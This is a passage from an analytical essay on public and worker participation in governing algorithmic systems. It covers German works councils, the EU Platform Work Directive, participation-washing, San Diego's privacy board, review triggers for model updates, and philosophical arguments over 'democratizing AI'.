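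| Start | December 2026, where countries have adopted it | Already in force | December 2027 for recruitment and managing staff |

### What co-determination has changed

Works councils can use a right to refuse only if they hear about a system in time. The best recent figures come from *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026), which surveyed managers in 2025 at 440 German companies with works councils and interviewed council members at 233 of them.

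Only 53% of the councils took part in introducing new technology, and 44% in monitoring its use. Just 35% had a say at the planning stage, when companies make the main design choices. About half reported little involvement at any stage, and Krzywdzinski and Wotschack say that these councils have to fight repeatedly even for rights the law guarantees them. Only 17% had used their right to an outside expert. The share of councils reporting disputes over whether a product counts as AI rose from 22% to 28% in a year. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that money may be part of the reason for these disputes, since the employer pays for advice about AI.

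Councils are catching up, though. The number of companies with a specific AI agreement rose from four in 2024 to 31 in 2025. The two surveys did not cover all the same companies, but the number also rose among the 160 that took part in both, from two to 12. The share of councils that said management gave them enough information to understand the AI in use rose from 25% to 37%.

These figures measure activity, but it is harder to show that employees are better off. heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation* reports that employees complain less often of stressful work where management involves the council from the start. This may be true, but the finding is based on interviews with managers and council members, not ordinary employees. Companies that treat staff well may also be more likely to involve the council, which could explain the difference.

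In the experiment reported in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez (2025) simulated an algorithmic management system with workers at three German manufacturing firms, changing its design to alter both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council members then discussed the options and agreed on a design that they thought would keep the productivity gains and give workers better jobs. It is encouraging that the two goals didn't have to conflict, but this was a simulation in only three firms, and nobody had to work under the chosen design.

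At Deutsche Telekom, the works council for the whole group has negotiated agreements on digital technology with management since 2016. Haipeter and colleagues (2024) credit the council with three instruments: a manifesto on AI, a digital roadmap and a new kind of "agile" agreement for IT systems. They consider the effects on employees important. But Telekom is a well-known success, so its experience is weak evidence about the half of councils that management tends to leave out.

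Employers disagree about how useful shared oversight is. CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), written for heads of human resources, advises companies to involve works councils early because acceptance is higher and work runs more smoothly when they do. The law firm Luther complains that some councils obstruct software merely to exercise their rights. Some probably do, but the conciliation committee exists to resolve such disputes, and lawyers mostly see negotiations that have gone wrong.

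### Two years and a weekly update

A platform that updates its app every week and does only the minimum number of evaluations will release about 104 versions in the two years between them. At the courier's company, the fault caused 68 wrongful suspensions in six months. It could cause about 270 if nobody looked for it until the next evaluation was due.

The directive allows at most two years between evaluations, and the company must oversee the system throughout. It must also tell workers' representatives about changes that affect working conditions before making them, but it has to consult them only about "substantial" changes. Suppose the company reduces the permitted distance between phone and customer from 150 metres to 100, by two metres a week. No single update looks substantial, but after 25 weeks the app suspends many more people.

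A good agreement would close this gap. It could forbid the company to go below 120 metres without consent and require it to send the union monthly suspension figures for each district. The CHRO Association advises writing agreements for categories of AI use because companies keep replacing their tools. That advice would also help workers here, since a rule about "any system that can suspend an account" would still apply after the company bought new software.

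### Workers without a works council

Many platform workers are self-employed, at least according to their contracts. Article 15 gives their representatives fewer rights, and only to protect personal data. They can obtain information about the systems, read the results of an evaluation and request a review for a member. They have no right to take part in the evaluation, and the duty to consult under Article 13 doesn't extend to them. According to Wray, member states can also decide whether to recognise such representatives. However, he cites two labour law researchers who argue that international law protects self-employed people's right to bargain collectively. Article 11 excludes anyone who also counts as a "business user" under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms.

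The directive may move some of these people into the stronger group. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a European Commission estimate that one in five platform workers has the wrong employment status.

Employees managed through an app can also have trouble electing a local works council. *No works council election for app/AI organisations*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes decisions by German regional labour courts on whether delivery areas can elect their own councils. In March 2025 the court in Cologne held that an area without its own management body can't, and that instructions from an app don't amount to management. So the more a company replaces local managers with software, the harder it is for its employees to elect a local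 council.

Works councils can still operate in the industry. Neumann (2025) studied how they reshape power and control at a single German food-delivery company, called BiteFleet in the thesis, *We were an authority they couldn’t bypass*.

### When workers and applicants want different things

Works councils represent people who already have jobs. In Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's survey, about 11% of companies used AI for a first screening of job applications. A candidate rejected by such a tool has no vote in the council and may never meet any of its members. The Platform Work Directive entitles candidates for platform work to a description of the systems before recruitment begins, but gives them no role in evaluating those systems.

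In the invented city, the caseworkers' interests often match the applicants'. If their representatives won 20 minutes per file instead of 12, reviewers could make more phone calls and the cleaner might get her money. But the representatives might well oppose a model that wrongly flagged fewer people if it also reduced the number of caseworkers.

The log of reviewers' clicks is a harder case. The cleaner might need it to prove that the review of her claim was a formality, but it also records everything the reviewer did that day. If the caseworkers had a German works council's right of consent, their representatives would have good reason to refuse the log, and the applicants would have no say in the decision.

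The two sides could probably compromise. The department could keep the log away from managers and let an independent auditor compare it with a random sample of refusals, with the reviewers' names removed. An applicant who challenged her refusal could see the entries for her own file. The claimants' council should join the negotiation, because otherwise the department and its staff could decide between themselves how much evidence applicants may have.

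## Why participation often changes little

Claimants who gain a place in the negotiations over the reviewers' log may still change nothing. Mushkani's 2026 atlas of 131 participatory AI projects is the fullest record of where affected people do have influence. The atlas can count a project at several stages.

| Stage at which people had influence | Projects | Share of the 131 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 | 65% |
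| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

People often help frame the problem or judge the results, but they seldom help build the model. Mushkani classes only three projects as co-governance.

These figures describe the atlas and don't measure how common participation is. Mushkani combined 95 projects from an earlier review with others found through keyword searches, links from civic-technology groups and targeted searches. Mushkani chose some of the additions to cover more governance arrangements, such as algorithm registers, which pushes up the figure of 72. The United States, Britain, Canada and Kenya supply 71 of the 131 projects, partly because Mushkani searched mainly in English and German. The entry rule matters even more, because it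 requires a documented way to influence decisions. The atlas would leave out a city that consulted residents but had no means of acting on their answers, so its count of six public consultations doesn't show that consultation is rare.

An older review, *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023), used a looser inclusion rule and found much less influence. It examined 80 research papers that described their own methods as participatory. All 80 projects let people shape the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model itself, for example its features or decision thresholds, and only eight involved them to shape the system's scope and purpose. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects. Of the 68 projects that asked people for their preferences or values, 57 did so only once. None let participants rule out AI, though this is partly a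 selection effect, because a project that dropped AI would be unlikely to produce a paper about designing it.

The increase from eight of 80 projects in the older review to 85 of 131 in Mushkani's is not evidence of progress, because Mushkani excluded the kind of project that makes up most of the older review.

### Late invitations and weak powers

People who join late can change little because earlier decisions are hard to undo. Before the invented city signs a contract, it can reject a model at no cost. Afterwards it would have to pay a penalty and admit a mistake, so the department will prefer to discuss the wording of the refusal letter rather than whether to use the model. Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners, who said that organisations often let people discuss how to deploy AI but not whether to deploy it.

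San Diego set up a Privacy Advisory Board to review the city's surveillance technology. Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (May 2026) reported that the board had not been told about a police contract for Flock Nova. Its chair, Tim Blood, wants a more formal process for involving members. Such a process would be most reliable if another step couldn't go ahead without it. In the invented city, for example, the finance office could refuse to release money for a model until the file contained the standing council's dated opinion. A general right to be involved is weaker, as many German works councils have found.

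Inviting people to take part early doesn't help them if the authority can ignore their advice. In June 2023 the San Diego board opposed a police plan for cameras on streetlights, partly because the plan didn't explain properly who would have access to the recordings, according to KPBS's *San Diego advisory board says ‘no’ to streetlight camera plan* (2023). The police argued that the law barred them from producing some documents and that they didn't have to answer all the board's questions, as Voice of San Diego's *It's time for City Hall to hit reset on surveillance oversight* (2023) recounts. A year later the police were speeding up installation of camera-equipped streetlights. Amsterdam likewise carried on with Smart Check when its Participation Council told it to stop.

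A leader's promise to act on citizens' proposals may not help much either. In 2019 France chose 150 citizens by lot to propose climate policies, and the president promised to submit their proposals to parliament or a referendum, or to implement them, "without a filter". Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, reports that they produced 149 proposals and that the government did not carry out most of them in their original form. The 2021 climate law did draw on their work, but the citizens had no power to make the president keep his promise.

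*Participatory AI* (Davies, Colom and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving participants clear targets, such as a specific model, standard or deployment that their input could change. Setting such targets takes little effort and lets people know what they are giving up their time for, but it doesn't bind anyone to act on their input. Where the authority has a record of ignoring advice, participants need a power that doesn't depend on its goodwill, such as the power to suspend a system until elected councillors vote.

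### Unpaid time, jargon and empty seats

The French convention paid all its members and made up lost earnings where necessary, but San Diego's board members are volunteers. In the March 2025 minutes of the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2025), Blood calls this a shortcoming and suggests that interns could help make up for it. Unpaid work excludes the people who can least afford to do it. A cleaner would have to turn down a shift to attend a meeting, while a retired official would lose no pay.

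Suppose the invented city pays its 15 council members €20 an hour for ten meetings a year, each three hours long with two hours of reading (all the city's figures are illustrative). That costs 15 × 10 × 5 × €20 = €15,000 a year, less than half of what Amsterdam paid Deloitte for its work on Smart Check. The city would also have to ensure that the fee didn't reduce a member's benefits, or she would still be working for nothing. Payment lets members attend, but the French case shows that they can still lose the argument.

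Once she is in the room, her experience may not fit the form developers want. Suppose she explains that one agency reports late every December. An engineer filling in a dataset column writes "income data: medium quality", which records neither the cause of the problem nor how to fix it. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) describes this problem among "brokers", the people who connect participants with development teams, and recommends educating participants and giving them a process for dealing with frustration and dissent. *Participation in AI* (Prabhakar, Arora and Arora, 2023) calls for translation between the groups in a project, so that each partly understands the others' skills and circumstances. Partial understanding can be enough, as it was for the participants at the Pittsburgh food charity. The city should pay for a translator who answers to the council,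 because one employed by the department might leave out objections the department finds awkward.

Members who do all this work and see little result tend to leave. KPBS (2024) reported that San Diego's board lost three members between February and April 2024, and that its chair at the time, Ike Anyanetu, cited health problems and frustration. By then, city departments had identified hundreds of surveillance technologies already in use but had sent the board few of them. A board that reviewed two a month would need twelve and a half years to review 300.

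By July, fewer than half of the nine seats on San Diego's privacy advisory board were filled, and it couldn't legally meet. The mayor had appointed no replacements, although his office had received a dozen applications in the past year, according to KPBS's *San Diego council president calls for nominations to privacy advisory board* (2024). During this gap, the police rushed to deploy the streetlight cameras for the Pride festival and Comic-Con (KPBS, 2024). A former member called the mayor's inaction intentional. The vacancies don't prove that, but they show that an official can stop a board from working by not filling its seats.

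The elected city council eventually brought the number of members up to seven. The invented city could have its elected council automatically fill any seat the executive leaves empty for 60 days. It could also appoint substitutes, stagger members' terms so that they don't all leave together, and let the standing council choose which systems to review. The standing council will do more good before its members tire if it starts with the model that can delay rent money and leaves the one that sorts the post until last.

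### Fear of retaliation and short funding

Benefits claimants may be afraid to criticise the department that pays them. This fear is hard to measure because people who stay away because of it seldom tell the organiser why.

A rule like Amsterdam's, against disadvantaging council members, is hard to enforce even when everybody behaves well. The invented city's model flags 6% of applications. If five council members each apply once a year, there is about a 27% chance that it flags at least one of them (1 − 0.94<sup>5</sup>). So about one year in four, a member will receive a demand for payslips soon after criticising the department, and neither she nor her colleagues can tell whether it is a coincidence. The city could send members' claims to a team that has no contact with the council and let the ombudsman check any refusal before it takes effect. People who would rather not appear at all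 could speak through an advice centre that keeps their names confidential.

Many projects also run out of money before the system they discussed has been used. One academic told Delgado and colleagues about starting a multi-year project in the hope of getting outside funding later. Others had to fit their work into a single semester or publish quickly. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) had already asked how participation could fit short academic funding cycles. When the grant ends, the participants leave, and nobody consults them again when the developer replaces the model. The atlas can't show how often this happens, because Mushkani found an end date for only 29 of the 131 projects.

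A city could pay for participation out of the system's running costs. If the invented city set aside a fixed share of the model's annual licence fee, the council would have money for as long as the department licensed the model. *Participatory AI* (2025), which shares its title with Davies and colleagues' essay, cites an argument for much larger investment, comparable to what made commercial AI possible at scale. Cities can start without that much investment. Davies and colleagues suggest that Paris's permanent citizens' assembly, which can propose legislation and monitor the city's policies, could take up AI in public services, so the city wouldn't need to create a new body.

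### How to recognise participation-washing

Participation-washing means using consultation to make a decision look legitimate when the participants could not change it. The term comes from work by Sloane and colleagues, which *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) summarises. Sloane's group distinguishes lasting relationships, in which a community helps to decide whether and how to build a system, from one-off consultation and from unpaid work such as supplying training data.

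Outsiders usually see only the authority's own account of participation. Mushkani argues that any claim of participation should at least state the stage at which it took place, the groups involved, which decisions they influenced and through what mechanism. A journalist or a claimants' group could ask for these details.

| Ask for | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The dates of the first meeting and of the contract | The contract came first | It renewed a system that people had already discussed |
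| The options people could choose | "No system" wasn't one of them | A law requires the system |
| A decision that changed as a result | The report counts participants but names no change | The participants liked the plan |
| The authority's reply to each objection | It thanked people for their input | The reply is not due yet |
| The participants' own account | Only the authority has published one | They asked for privacy |

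No single sign is conclusive, so the best follow-up is to ask the department what answer from participants would have stopped or changed the plan, and who would have had to act on it. If the department can't name such an answer, it should not have presented the meetings as evidence of public support.

People who run a weak consultation aren't necessarily cynical. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and thought that was better than nothing. Two hours may be plenty for dealing with a confusing screen, but it is participation-washing if the department then claims in a press release that claimants "co-designed" the model. Davies and colleagues consider bad participation worse than none, with some reason, since it also tires people whose help the department will need later.

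The word "democratise" can mislead in a similar way. Technology companies often use it to mean making their tools cheaper or easier to use. Lin, in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, warns of "democracy washing" when such a vague label shields a company's practices from scrutiny. A city that gave every claimant a free chatbot would democratise access to AI in this sense without giving claimants any more say in decisions about their rent money.

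### When the city buys its model

Suppose the invented city also pays for access to a general-purpose language model, which summarises each file for the reviewer and drafts the letter to the applicant. The provider sells the same model to thousands of customers. The city's panel raises five objections.

| Objection | Who can fix it | What the city can do |
|---|---|---|
| The provider trained the model on people's writing without permission | The provider | Choose another model, or none |
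| The model misreads letters from people still learning the language | Mainly the provider | Test it on such letters, and have staff read them if it fails |
| Summaries leave out payment dates | The city | Instruct the model to list every date, and show the payslips beside the summary |
| Reviewers read the summary before the file | The city | Change the order on the screen |
| Refusal letters don't identify the disputed figure | The city | Use a fixed template with a space for it |

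Suresh and colleagues call the limit in the first two rows a "participatory ceiling". A foundation model is a large model that others adapt to many tasks. It has no particular users or purpose while its developer is training it, so nobody can say which communities to invite or what harm to discuss. The developer also isn't accountable to those communities. In the most common of the company methods they examined, contractors compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to prefer the winners. In another, Anthropic polled about 1,000 US adults on rules for a model and used the most widely supported ones in training. Participants could influence the rules, but had little say over whether the company built the model or what other data it used.

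*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) calls democratic control of large language models "illusory" because of the effort needed to design and produce them, but allows that it might be possible for small, specialised systems. The city's original scoring model does one job with a limited set of records, and a panel can debate each one. If a fixed template and a simple list of payments would do the language model's job, the city shouldn't buy the language model, which its panel can't change.

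If it does buy one, Suresh and colleagues recommend working at two levels above the foundation. At the "surface", people shape a single use, as in the last three rows of the table. The "subfloor" lies between the surface and the foundation and serves a whole field, where organisations share technical tools, norms and governance. For example, benefits departments in ten cities could build one shared set of test letters with claimants' groups, so that each panel would not have to start again. The proposal rests on worked examples from clinical care, finance and journalism, and nobody has yet shown that it gives people more power. But it directs their effort to decisions that somebody nearby can make. Young, in *Participatory AI begin with the most affected people*, also thinks the tension between local input and a single system deployed at scale can be resolved.

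The contract decides how much of this survives. Before signing, the city could ask for:

- the right to keep using a version that the panel has approved, for a fixed period after the provider releases a new one
- written notice of every change, with a test copy
- access to the logs and the right to publish error rates, so that trade secrecy doesn't cover the city's own decisions
- a written answer from the provider to any objection that the panel passes on
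- the right to leave without a penalty if the provider withdraws the approved version or won't fix a serious fault

A single city may be too small a customer to get all of these, but ten cities buying together would have a better chance. If the provider refuses, the panel will at least know before the purchase which of its future objections no one will be able to address.

### When the model changes faster than people can meet

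Ter-Minassian sets out the case that AI develops too quickly for democratic deliberation and that experts may handle urgent decisions better. The French convention needed seven sessions over several months, and its members still had too little time to properly consider the public's suggestions, which numbered more than 1,000.

The city has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose the provider releases a new version every month. City staff take a week to test one, the council takes eight weeks to give its opinion, the most Amsterdam's ordinance allowed, and the department takes two weeks to decide. By the end of those 11 weeks, the provider has released two more versions, and the one the council reviewed is no longer in use.

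The city doesn't have to install every release immediately, so deliberation only needs to keep up with the versions it adopts. A contract that keeps the approved version available for 12 weeks would give the council time to finish deliberating. The city can then combine three arrangements, each of which fails in a different way.

A standing mandate lets the council review the system whenever it likes and requires it to at set times, perhaps twice a year. Its members already know the payroll problem, so they don't need a month of briefings. But a bad update installed the day after a review could run for six months before the next scheduled one.

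Triggers for renewed consultation close part of that gap. For the scoring model, the city could keep 1,000 past applications whose correct outcome it knows and run each new version on them, without affecting anyone's payment. If the flag changes in more than 30 cases, the council has to meet. Because both versions score the same files, the city doesn't need to wait ten weeks for enough new applications. It should count changed cases and not just the total number of flags, since a version that stops flagging 40 people and starts flagging 40 others leaves the total unchanged. It should also set a lower trigger for small groups, because a new version could affect many of their members without changing more than 30 cases overall.

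Staff must compare each new version with the last one the council approved. If four updates in a row each change 20 flags, none reaches the trigger when staff compare it with the one before, although together they may have changed 80. The test can't show how a version will treat a kind of application that wasn't in the old files, or whether reviewers will use it differently. The language model's wording varies from one attempt to the next, so staff would first have to run the approved version twice to learn how much the summaries differ when nothing has changed.

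The strictest arrangement is a limit on unreviewed updates, which blocks any change that can affect a payment until the council agrees to it. This gives applicants the most protection from new faults, but it also leaves old faults in place longest because repairs have to wait too. The city could let staff install urgent repairs immediately. To keep staff from learning to call every update urgent, each repair would expire after 60 days unless the council approved it.

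Oversight of a model that can delay someone's rent should probably rely mostly on triggers. The strict limit should probably apply only to changes to the threshold, the data and the kinds of decision the model supports, because a veto over every software repair would exhaust the council within a year.

### The case against "democratizing" AI

All these remedies take money and time, and some philosophers doubt they are worth it. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that the demand rests on weak grounds and is the wrong response to the injustices that inspire it. He also argues that greater participation would duplicate existing institutions, use resources in ways that lead to injustice, and create moral blind spots of its own.

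*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) sets out the premises of the first objection. Democratic participation needs a justification because it is expensive and slow, and may lead to worse-informed decisions. Coercive power could justify it, as could pervasive effects on people's lives or a system of cooperation that people are drawn into. In Himmelreich's view, AI provides none of these justifications. It is coercive only in areas that were already coercive, such as government and the courts, and the pervasive effects come from the society around it.

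Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in a modern society can't opt out of AI, and that this is a form of coercion even if no single system forces anyone to do anything. They add that it makes little sense to blame society and excuse the technology, because designers build values into a system, for instance when they define "fair". They agree with Himmelreich that involving everybody is neither feasible nor desirable, and would involve representative groups instead.

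Their first reply uses the word "coercion" so broadly that it would justify public participation in almost any widespread technology, including electricity meters. The argument for participation in the benefits model doesn't need such a broad meaning. A benefits office has power over people's income and they have nowhere else to go, so Himmelreich would already count it as coercive. He could answer that the office needs democratic control with or without AI, and that an elected council provides it. The dispute is then about whether elected councils actually control such systems. Amsterdam's council heard of Smart Check too late to decide whether officials should develop it.

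Lin attacks a different premise, arguing that Himmelreich mostly treats democracy as competitive elections or the fair adding-up of votes. Those methods can let a majority overrule the people a system harms. In a citizens' jury, by contrast, a randomly selected group studies and discusses a question before recommending anything. Britain's National Institute for Health Research convened two such juries in 2019 on how to weigh an AI system's accuracy against its explainability. Lin concedes that a government might follow a jury's recommendation only when it likes it. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) also accept that democratisation may have drawbacks, but they consider eight common sceptical arguments misconceived.

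Himmelreich's conclusion is milder than his title. He wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic without broadening and deepening participation. A small standing council that can force elected councillors to vote on a benefits model comes close to that. His objections apply much more strongly to inviting 200,000 residents to vote on the threshold, or to holding a consultation for every piece of software a city buys.

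### Do law and ownership matter more?

Maas and Moreno Inglés support participatory AI, but think it can't shift power while the law and the economy stay as they are.

The first complaint is that developers keep arbitrary power. A kind dictator is still a dictator, because his subjects have no guarantee that he will stay kind. In the same way, a developer who can decide whom to invite, which comments to use and when to stop has given up no power, however well the meetings go. The proposed remedy is "participation teeth". The law would require an independent person, trained in involving stakeholders, to take part in the design process, suggest whom to include and check what the developers did with the input. Developers would have to disclose how they used it, and participants could contest the result.

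EU law has few binding requirements of this kind. In *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act*, Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues found 12 recitals in the act's explanatory preamble that mention some form of participation. Among the act's articles, only Article 95, on voluntary codes of conduct, explicitly promotes stakeholder participation. The GDPR goes slightly further by requiring organisations that assess the risks of data processing to seek the views of the people concerned, but only "where appropriate". Ullstein and colleagues point out that many of the AI Act's duties still leave room for participation. Developers have to judge which risks are foreseeable and how much remaining risk is acceptable, and affected people could help with both.

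The San Diego and German works council cases partly support the first complaint. The San Diego board depended on officials to send it technologies to review, answer its questions and fill its seats, and at various times they failed to do so. Works councils have much stronger rights, yet many employers still leave them out, so a legal right also requires people with the time and knowledge to use it.

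The second complaint is that participants in a design workshop can't change who owns AI. A few companies control the computing power and data behind large AI systems, and deals by firms such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft made up two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023. Maas and Moreno Inglés suggest exploring cooperatives owned by workers or several groups of stakeholders, and forms of social ownership at the lowest level that works, from local to global, though they acknowledge that nobody has a clear plan for getting there.

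If the ten cities jointly owned their language model, they could retrain it when it misread claimants' letters, instead of asking a provider to consider the problem. Ownership would do less about the other obstacles. Amsterdam built Smart Check itself and could change every variable in it, but the Participation Council still couldn't stop it. Public ownership lets claimants challenge more of how a model works, but they also need a share in the decisions, which the department can give them whether it owns the model or rents it.
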